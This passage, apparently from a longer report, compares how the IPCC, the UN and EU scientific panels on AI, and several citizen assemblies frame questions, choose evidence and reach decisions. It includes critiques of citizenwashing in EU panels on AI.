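In return, governments find it harder to dispute the findings later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of a report they had approved. De Pryck and Hulme consider approval one of the main reasons policymakers hold the IPCC in high regard, which is a form of perceived legitimacy. The UN's biodiversity panel has copied the procedure, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is modelled partly on the IPCC. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate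 lawsuits, which governments presumably did not intend. The economist Charles Kolstad, another of the Berlin authors, told National Geographic that moving policymakers away from the process would be a mistake.

A government's approval of IPCC findings doesn't commit it to act on them. In October 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but asked the IPCC to record that approval did not mean endorsing all the findings. At the UN climate summit that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. Legislators also may not know the findings their government has approved. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a study of how well people understand when global emissions must peak, found that British parliamentarians, like the public, tend to think there is more time than there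 is. Approval still gives governments an agreed set of facts to argue from, which is useful in a negotiation among 195 countries.

### Governments set the 1.5 °C limit, and scientists then studied it

Governments, not the IPCC, set the acceptable level of warming. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, governments broadly backed a limit of 2 °C. Caribbean states argued that this much warming would threaten their communities' survival and pressed for a review. Governments set up a series of expert dialogues, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. They also invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5 °C would involve.

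Scientists had paid little attention to that limit until then. According to the Berlin summary, when delegates asked about scenarios that kept greenhouse gases below 430 parts per million, roughly the level needed for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, the authors said that only two studies included such scenarios. After Paris, researchers produced many more, and the 2018 special report compared the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming and described how fast emissions would have to fall.

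This order is reasonable. Scientists can estimate how many more people a warmer world would expose to floods or drought, but science alone cannot determine how much exposure is too much, and the IPCC's summaries assess options without recommending any. Governments chose the 1.5 °C limit before anyone had worked out in detail what meeting it would take, although experts had contributed beforehand through the dialogues. The 2018 report then gave the limit much more influence than its cautious wording in the agreement had suggested.

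### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments also decide when the IPCC publishes, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on a schedule for the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of collective progress every five years, and the next one ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. If the assessment's three volumes come out too late for negotiators to use, the stocktake will rest partly on older science.

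Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. These countries argue that a faster schedule would harm scientific rigour, overload reviewers and make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

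In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), they also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis". They did narrow the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

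| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the first and fourth would deliver everything before COP33. Even with these, the volumes on effects and mitigation would appear after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

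The governments met again online in the first week of December and agreed a budget for 2027 early on 4 December. They put off deciding the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing in time for the stocktake would need a decision by the end of 2026. The IPCC said in a press release that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "misleading" because it would do so under very difficult conditions (quoted in Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

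The worry about participation has some basis. In a 2009 IPCC survey, 31.6% of the developing and former communist countries that replied had carried out no government review of any recent IPCC report, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. A shorter schedule would not help the first group. However, the least developed countries, which have the fewest staff for this work, are among those asking for the earlier dates. Delay also suits governments that would rather not face new findings on emission cuts in 2028. Whatever their motives, governments can use the schedule to control which evidence counts without altering the evidence itself.

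### The Global Assembly

Ordinary people cannot take part in the IPCC's process. Observer organisations can nominate authors and attend meetings, but they are mostly research bodies, campaign groups and industry associations. Only governments can approve the text.

The first Global Assembly, in 2021, asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way. Its organisers picked random points on the world map and drew 100 people from the surrounding areas. The members met online and deliberated on a climate briefing prepared by experts. Their People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth went to COP26, the climate summit in Glasgow that November, but it had no formal place in the negotiations.

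The second assembly, on food and climate, met from 17 January to 14 March 2026. It was asked what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share and eat food to ensure everyone has enough while dealing with the causes and effects of climate change (*Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026)). The words "if any" let members answer that nothing should change, an option missing from the question put to the Irish panel.

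*The Civic Assembly*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes a two-stage lottery. In September 2025 an algorithm chose 105 points on the map, using a NASA database to make more populated places more likely to be picked. The organisers limited the number of points in any one country or region, required points in at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured places most exposed to climate change. They then found a community organisation near each point to act as host and recruit five to ten candidates. In January a second algorithm chose one candidate per point, so that the group would resemble the world's population in gender, age, education and other traits.

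The first stage is close to a fair draw, but the second depends on whom each host knows and trusts. One member, Abraham Jayariyu from Colombia, is a leader of the Indigenous Wayúu people. Leaders have as much right to a seat as anyone, but a local organisation is more likely to think of them than of a neighbour who never comes to meetings. The algorithm could select only from the names it received.

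Members spent 42 hours in 14 online sessions, in working groups arranged by time zone, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. The organisers paid members for their time, and each host translated for one member. This lets people take part who speak none of the world's major languages, and it probably explains how the assembly could reach small communities at all. But everything a member hears and says may pass through one interpreter, and a facilitator who doesn't speak the member's language cannot check the translation.

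Experts contributed learning materials and talks on climate, diet, farming and sustainability. Members combined this material with their own experience, explored scenarios and weighed who would gain and lose from each approach. They produced 22 "Calls to Action". According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members questioned and challenged one another until they reached consensus. This is the organisers' own account, and people from more than 60 countries can agree more easily on general calls than on who should pay for them.

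The assembly had a more supportive government than its predecessor. The assembly supported Brazil's presidency of COP30, which wanted to create a citizens' track in the UN climate talks, and Brazil's importance as a food producer influenced the choice of subject. But COP30 took place in Belém in November 2025, two months before the members first met, so they could not influence it. The organisers address the assembly's calls to everyone from local communities to global institutions, so in practice nobody in particular has a duty to respond. The clearest effect they report is that Anna Mbabazi, a member from Uganda, took the discussion back to her village, where people continued it in an assembly of their own.

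### Governments without citizens, citizens without governments

| | The IPCC | The Global Assembly of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who frames the question? | Governments, who approve each report's outline | The organisers, with a subject that fitted Brazil's priorities |
| Who chooses the evidence? | Scientists, though governments can remove findings from the summary | The organisers and the experts they invited; members added their own experience |
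| Who sets the acceptable level of risk or cost? | Governments, in the UN climate talks | Members, but only in their own recommendations |
| Who takes the final decision? | Governments, in the talks and at home | Governments and others, with no duty to respond |

The Global Assembly and the IPCC also represent the world differently. The assembly has 105 seats for about 8.2 billion people, or one for every 78 million. The organisers capped each country's share because a strictly proportional draw would give India and China about 37 seats between them. Saint Lucia, with about 180,000 people, would get a member roughly once in 400 assemblies. At the IPCC it has a delegation like any other country's, and it was among the 30 most active governments in approving the sixth assessment. Each system can leave out people the other includes, but a small island with a great deal to lose is much better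 off at a meeting of states.

The assembly's advantage was that its members had no negotiating position to protect. They could have discussed emissions by income group without any foreign ministry intervening, because their conclusions had no official consequences. If governments agreed to respond to a future assembly's recommendations, they would have a reason to fight over its question and its experts, as they already do over the outlines of IPCC reports.

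## UN and EU scientific panels on AI and the proposed citizens' track

Like the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on AI assesses published research for governments, but governments do not approve its text. The EU's panel can formally warn the regulator about a dangerous model. Neither panel has members chosen by lottery. Campaigners want to connect citizen panels to the UN's work, but so far the UN has given them side events and no formal role.

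### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They do no research of their own. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs. The panel does not cover military AI. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which cannot make rules.

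According to the UN's *FAQ* on its scientific panel, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members, 19 of them women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN records show that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said, as the Inquirer reported, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

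At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. It covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

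That dilemma is inductive risk on a global scale, and the panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend how long governments should wait. Its co-chairs spoke more freely in the press release. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Ressa's remark is a judgement about companies' incentives that some governments would have contested if they had been editing the text.

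The panel presented the report at the opening of the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

### Speed, and what it costs

The UN's AI panel reports every year, while the IPCC reports every six or seven. Neither governments nor UN officials review or approve the panel's findings, so government delegations cannot delete figures from its reports, as they did from an IPCC summary in Berlin in 2014.

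Governments can more easily disown a report they have not approved, and the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, had already voted against the panel's appointments. Speed also limits quality control, because the IPCC's rounds of review could not fit into four months. Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. But a yearly report can quickly correct mistakes in the previous one, and a six-year-old assessment would be nearly useless in a field that changes month by month.

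The UN panel's rules lack detail. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and make decisions. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not say who should write the panel's procedures. Outsiders therefore have little information about how its 40 members settle disagreements.

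Before the negotiations ended, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course, in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes, including objections, but could not remove findings. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea.

Governments have kept some control in other ways. They appoint the members, and the panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review scheduled for September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel will publish its next report about four months before that review, which gives it some reason to avoid displeasing many governments.

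### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Oweke took part in the dispute over independence, representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says the developing countries wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more influence over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution requires only "due consideration" of governments' nominees. Both positions had merit. Berlin showed how governments can interfere with inconvenient findings, but a panel without any link to governments may neglect the countries with the fewest researchers.

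Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of the large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it does not exclude anyone for having such interests. There is a case for including company researchers, because much of the knowledge about the most capable models comes from inside the companies. Oweke worries that industry funds so much AI research that work on AI's social effects already suffers, and that some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing their own employees' unwelcome findings. Four members cannot outvote 36, but the panel may divide into working groups, and in a group of six, one company employee with the best technical knowledge could strongly influence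 the draft.

Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role in the panel, because its agencies compete for money and mandates. They wanted UN staff to provide administrative help, and did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. According to the UN, the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, and the secretariat also gives "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but a part-time panel that must report every year will rely heavily on its staff.

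### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members must have expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, so the four company employees on the UN panel would not qualify.

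The EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, a class with extra safety duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer and test the model. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it can require changes to the model, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin in August 2026.

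The EU AI Act sets different standards of proof for different steps. The scientific panel can issue an alert based on suspicion, but the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This is a sensible way to handle inductive risk, because a mistaken order could harm a company and its customers much more than an unnecessary investigation would. The panel's weak point is its access to information, since it has to ask the Commission to request a developer's internal documents.

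The AI Office must inform the AI Board, where national governments are represented, before using its powers, but the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether the panel has issued one.

| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | EU scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who frames the question? | The General Assembly set the broad subject; the panel picks topics within it, and the Dialogue's co-chairs pick the meeting's themes | The AI Act defines the grounds for an alert; the panel decides when to raise one |
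| Who chooses the evidence? | The 40 experts, from existing research | The experts, who need the Commission's help to get company documents |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk or cost? | Neither body; governments and companies do so separately | Legislators in general terms, the Commission in each case |
| Who takes the final decision? | National governments and companies | The Commission |

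### Five ways to bring citizens in

In 2024 Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, published a paper on worldwide public deliberation with two partner organisations. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offers five templates:

1. **Deliberative review.** Citizens consider a scientific report or the agenda of an AI summit, and their response goes to the people meeting there.
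2. **A global assembly.** An independent citizen panel with members from around the world deliberates on AI.
3. **Distributed dialogues.** Groups in many places discuss AI locally, and organisers bring the results together.
4. **Collective intelligence.** Software gathers and sorts the views of large numbers of people online.
5. **AI as an added topic.** Organisers of other deliberative processes include questions about AI.

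Only the first starts from experts' work, so it is the closest to a hybrid design. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes regional panels that would meet before an event and public delegates or rapporteurs who would attend it. If the organisers applied this to the UN panel's report, citizens in each region would read it, question some of its authors and agree on a response, which their delegates would present at the Dialogue. The experts would keep control of the findings, but citizens could point out questions that the experts had missed. Citizens could also consider how much evidence governments should wait for, a question that the panel raised but may not answer.

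The schedule leaves citizens little time to review the panel's report before the Dialogue. In 2026 the panel published its report on 1 July and the Dialogue opened on 6 July, while the second Global Assembly took eight weeks. Citizens would need either a draft two or three months early, which the experts might find hard to supply in a yearly cycle, or permission to respond to the previous year's report. The second option would have worked for the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, because citizens would have had ten months with the preliminary report. Their response would arrive after a new report had come out, but this matters little for the question of how much evidence to demand, since people's tolerance for risk is unlikely to change as fast as the models do.

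Citizens would also review the report only after experts had chosen its subjects and evidence. They could complain about omissions, but in a yearly cycle nothing would change until the next edition, and then only if the experts agreed.

### The Citizens' Track and its docking points

Shortly after the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, asked the scientific panel to cover AI's social and environmental effects and public attitudes to AI. They also asked the UN to give citizens a standing place in the Dialogue. They cited a review of more than 320 pieces of international evidence on what people think about AI, which found uneven quality and gaps in the evidence on marginalised groups. An expert panel could sort such evidence without any change to its mandate. The panel met part of the first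 request, since the seven subjects in its preliminary report include economic, environmental and cultural effects, but the report does not include public attitudes as a subject.

Tim Davies of Connected by Data then helped turn the second request into a campaign for a "Citizens' Track". *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), Connected by Data's notes from a March meeting, set out a plan for a position paper by July and a collection of cases. The campaign published its white paper on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened.

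The paper's main idea is the "docking point", a place in an official process where decision-makers have committed themselves to hear public deliberation and respond to it. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks leaders to create docking points, funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that link them to global meetings, and practitioners to produce good evidence for people to discuss. The campaign's submission to the Dialogue's co-chairs is more concrete (Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It asks for:

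- public input to the agenda before each Dialogue, and slots on the main programme for a transnational citizen panel;
- a request to the scientific panel to fill the gaps in evidence on public attitudes;
- live link-ups in which citizens meeting elsewhere question experts in the hall;
- a record of how public input changed the discussions, sent back to the people who took part.

The last item, a published record, would cost the least and might achieve the most. Nobody had a duty to answer the Global Assembly's recommendations, and a record would at least show who had ignored them. It would not oblige governments to agree. Docking points give citizens a hearing and some influence over the agenda, but they do not change who makes the final decision.

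The campaigners overstate their evidence. Davies calls it "clear" that public participation can cut through geopolitical and corporate gridlock. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that a new casebook supporting the white paper covers more than 80 processes on AI in the past five years, involving over 200,000 people in more than 95 countries. That is an average of about 2,500 people each, far more than a citizen panel can hold, so some must have been mass consultations. The processes show that organisers can get people to discuss AI almost anywhere, but not that deadlocked governments or companies gave way as a result. Citizen panels on climate policy, which have a longer record, had most influence when politicians were already willing to act.

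### What the Dialogue took up

The UN made the white paper's launch an official side event. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) briefly describes a workshop on next steps that campaigners, practitioners and funders held at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September and listed four areas of emerging agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are AI's promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, respect for human rights and especially the protection of children, and international cooperation. The fourth includes "multistakeholder engagement", which at the UN usually means companies, universities and organised campaign groups, but none of the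 four mentions public deliberation.

Other campaigners did not press hard for the proposed citizens' track either. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the meeting and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. Most of their requests on procedure, such as more speaking slots, help with visas and two weeks' notice of changes, would help organisations that already attend. These requests are reasonable, but an organisation speaks for its members or its cause, and a citizen panel is meant to include people with no tie to either. Participants in the 8 July event, which included the workshop, came closer to the Citizens' Track's complaint. They concluded that global AI governance had yet to show how anyone's input shaped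 the outcome (Global Network Initiative, *Report Launch*).

Some proposals would give scientists more influence over the Dialogue's agenda. The two new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities before the 2027 review. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the scientific panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the meeting. If they do, experts will help frame the questions as well as supply the evidence. The proposed Citizens' Track would involve the public at the same stage, but nobody has yet proposed how the co-chairs should combine expert and public input.

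Even a well-designed link between a citizen panel and the UN dialogue might connect citizens to the wrong discussion. Three legal scholars who read the governments' statements found little in them on where states could deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. They thought access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments (EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). That priority makes sense, since most of the 163 countries have no frontier developer and many people without good computing. But a citizen panel attached to the dialogue would have little effect on when a company must stop training a model.

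The campaign may find a better opening at the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, which is separate from the Dialogue. The Swiss foreign ministry helped fund the Citizens' Track's early work, though that does not commit it to giving citizens a place at the summit. According to Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign has held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies since September, so it is building the local part of its plan while it waits for an invitation for the global part.

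### One global panel or many local ones

Some supporters of citizen panels doubt that a global panel is the right goal. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2024) advocate "AI localism", the idea that towns, cities and regions should take a leading part in governing AI. Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, helped design the permanent citizen panels in Paris, Brussels and German-speaking Belgium.

One argument for local panels is that AI affects places differently. A town short of water may care most about a new data centre, while a town with many call centres may care most about jobs. A single global panel has to find wording that suits both, which pushes it towards general statements, and it has no members from many countries. Local panels can hear from people who know the place, and they can address someone with the power to act, such as a council that buys software or grants planning permission. Discussions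 held in many places have also had some success at national level. Over six weeks in 2025, teachers in Britain used a common toolkit to run classroom discussions of AI in education with more than 1,000 pupils. Davies reports that the results led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools, although Connected by Data was involved in the project and is not a neutral judge of it.

Patel and Wilson (2025) argue the opposite in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* They hold that power over AI lies at the global level, with a few large companies and state-backed laboratories, and that national rules mostly respond to harm after it happens. In their view, countries racing one another will not restrain those companies, so the public needs a global body too. Both help run the Global Citizens' Assembly. They expected it to begin deliberating on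 AI in early 2026, but when it met that January, its subject was food and climate.

Patel and Wilson are right that local panels cannot deal with the largest decisions. A city can keep a chatbot out of its schools but has no say in whether a company trains a more dangerous successor. However, a global citizen panel would have no power over the company either. Governments have shown more power over companies. The White House forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026, and the European Commission can order a recall. A citizen panel advising one of them would be more likely to influence a decision than a UN panel, but it would leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

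The Citizens' Track would feed the results of local assemblies into a global meeting. Whoever wrote the common questions and merged hundreds of answers into one message would hold much of the power that the campaign wants to spread. Local organisers may also fill their meetings with volunteers, in which case the results would reflect whoever turned up. Davies's submission to the co-chairs proposes that affected communities take each decision at the lowest possible level. For a school's chatbot, that may be the school. For the release of a frontier model, the lowest level with any power to block it is a national government or the EU, and neither Washington nor Brussels has asked a citizen panel what it should refuse.

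## Citizen panels that have deliberated on AI

Public bodies have asked citizen panels about AI since at least 2019. The commissioners include a data regulator, a foreign ministry, a university and an American county, and most asked how to use AI well. The table lists four of these panels. It also includes a European Commission panel on virtual worlds because the researchers who make the most serious accusation against such panels studied it together with the Belgian one.

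| Panel | Commissioner | Members | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manchester and Coventry, 2019 | Britain's data regulator and a patient safety research centre | 36, in two groups | How much does an explanation matter if it makes an AI system less accurate? |
| EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | European Commission | 150 | What should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds? |
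| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should Europe focus on for five years? |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL, a technology university in Lausanne | 40 | What should politicians and society do about AI? |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | County council | 40 or 29 (accounts differ) | How should the county use AI in its services? |

### Accuracy or explanation: Britain, 2019

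In 2019 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions AI systems make about people. Many specialists stressed the importance of explanations, but the most accurate systems were often the hardest to explain, so requiring explanations could lead to worse decisions. The ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester wanted to know how members of the public would weigh explanations against accuracy.

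Two panels, which the organisers called Citizens' Juries, each had 18 randomly selected members and met for five days in February and March, according to the Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that helped to run them. Members compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained. They considered four scenarios, two in healthcare and two outside it, and voted individually for the system they preferred in each.

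Members put accuracy above explanation in the healthcare scenarios, but in the other two they valued explanation at least as highly. This makes sense because a patient who may be having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant can use the reasons to do better next time. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the paper on the results, concludes that citizens may care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume. Specialists had tended to treat explanation as a general duty, but the members thought its value depended on the decision.

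This is a judgement about values, and 36 informed citizens are as entitled to make it as the specialists are. But they cannot show how common the view is, and people from the bodies that commissioned and ran the panels helped to write the paper. The design also made the choice simpler than it would be in a hospital, because members took each system's accuracy as given. Explanations are one way for doctors to discover that a system is less accurate than its makers believe, so someone who doubted the accuracy figures could share the members' values and still insist on explanations.

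Panel members and policymakers discussed the results at a workshop in May 2019, and the findings fed into the ICO's guidance, according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester. ICO (2019), an interim report written with the Alan Turing Institute, set out the research and the plan for the guidance. The ICO probably used the panels' work so quickly because it had guidance to write and an unsettled question affected that guidance. The systems the panels considered each did one job, so the results are now mainly of historical interest for AI policy, but they remain a clear example of citizens changing how experts see a trade-off.

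### Belgium's panel of 2024

Belgium chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the occasion to bring 60 randomly selected Belgians to Brussels to discuss AI. They met over three weekends between February and April. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could no longer influence that law. The ministry said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies. The more specific target was the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–29, which governments adopted that June.

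Members agreed on nine key messages, voting on each in a full session. The Belgian Presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), groups them under subjects such as work, education, economic power, research, the environment and deepfakes. The message on work was that AI should help people without replacing them. At the close, an official promised to pass the results on to politicians. The organisers had asked for broad "visions" rather than recommendations, so it is hard to say what acting on the messages would have involved, and therefore whether anyone did.

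Missions Publiques, a consultancy that had also organised France's climate convention, ran the panel with two other firms. The organisers picked more than 40 experts to speak to the members. Their choice of experts is central to criticism of the panel.

### The charge of citizenwashing

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the Belgian panel and the Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds of "citizenwashing", in which an authority appears to act for a representative group of people while ruling out any serious use of what the group says. They argue that the panels built support for existing EU policy, which the largest technology companies had already shaped by lobbying. Both researchers attended every session of the two panels, took notes, spoke to organisers and members, and recorded which organisations the experts came from.

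They first cite the questions put to the panels. The Commission asked the members what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which did not allow them to answer that the EU should not invest in such worlds. The Belgian organisers likewise assumed that AI would keep growing, and stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

The choice of experts narrowed the discussion further. In the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff supplied the most expert input, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. Organisers played a three-minute promotional video by the carmaker Renault as part of the evidence, without presenting a critical view alongside it. At the end of the first weekend, both experts and an improvised comedy troupe answered the members' written questions. On the last weekend, one member was still asking for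 a definition of the metaverse, the shared virtual world that was the panel's subject.

Instead of a briefing document, the Belgian members received a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. Most of the experts came from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart found none from trade unions or digital rights groups. In one session, a member asked why a talk on AI in warfare kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and a moderator cut the question short.

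The most damaging detail is that the organisers changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the mood, because they thought members had been too critical of AI in the earlier sessions. They were correcting the members' opinion, whereas adding a missing viewpoint would have been reasonable. Petit and Oleart report that no expert had made a frontal critique of AI that needed balancing.

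The results fitted EU policy in many respects. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation and the labour market. Members asked for binding legislation in only one recommendation, and mentioned penalties for companies in only one. The Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds three months later, and cited the members mainly where they supported its arguments. The Belgian members called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between companies and the state in their visions.

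Petit and Oleart give stronger evidence that organisers tried to steer the panels than that the steering worked. There was no second panel with other experts for comparison, and Belgians who worry about jobs may favour investment without any prompting. The researchers acknowledge that their reading is partly subjective, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They also judge the Belgian results too harshly. They see little attention to environmental and social effects, yet the panel's report has one chapter on AI's ecological footprint and another on economic power. In its statement on the results, published by Press Club Brussels, the Presidency presented the environment, deepfakes and economic systems as the panel's urgent concerns.

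Before the study, the organisers said that they wanted to begin with what citizens thought and felt about AI instead of a formal presentation, and that the panel's message was for society as well as for politicians. This would explain the missing briefing document, but it does not answer the charge that they chose new experts because the members were too critical.

Petit and Oleart accept public deliberation but want it tied to trade unions, parties and campaign groups that can take up a panel's conclusions or attack them. This would make it harder for an organiser to pass off a managed result as the will of the people. It would also bring in the organised interests that random selection is partly meant to keep out, so these groups probably belong among the witnesses and overseers, as in the oversight group that advised Britain's Climate Change Committee.

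### EPFL's panel in French-speaking Switzerland

The AI Center at EPFL organised its panel with the University of Geneva in November 2025 and paid for it together with a private foundation. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran the four-day panel.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report, gives unusually full figures on recruitment. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI and 177 of those were willing to attend on all four days. The organisers then drew 40 by weighted lottery. Because many people answered the questionnaire without volunteering, the organisers could measure some of the bias that volunteering introduces:

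| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University or equivalent education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically on the right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery overcorrected the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of right-wing members, a difference of one or two people in a group this size. Nobody knows how the nine in ten who ignored the letter differ from the rest. EPFL suspects that some of them felt they knew too little about AI, and their absence would matter in a panel meant to represent the public.

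Members had more freedom to choose what to discuss than the Belgians did. They identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five, and drafted objectives and proposals for each. Their evidence was less varied than the Belgians' evidence. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center and one of the panel's organisers, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. Members also heard from two national politicians and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++.

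The report counts 20 proposals, although its English version lists 19. They include:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies;
- an independent body to audit whether AI tools and their users meet ethical standards;
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses;
- a label that certifies work as made by humans.

The members settled disagreements by vote, but the report does not give the counts. One of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. They may have arrived at this proposal on their own, since 57% of questionnaire respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But EPFL commissioned the panel, supplied its main expert and stood to gain from its advice.

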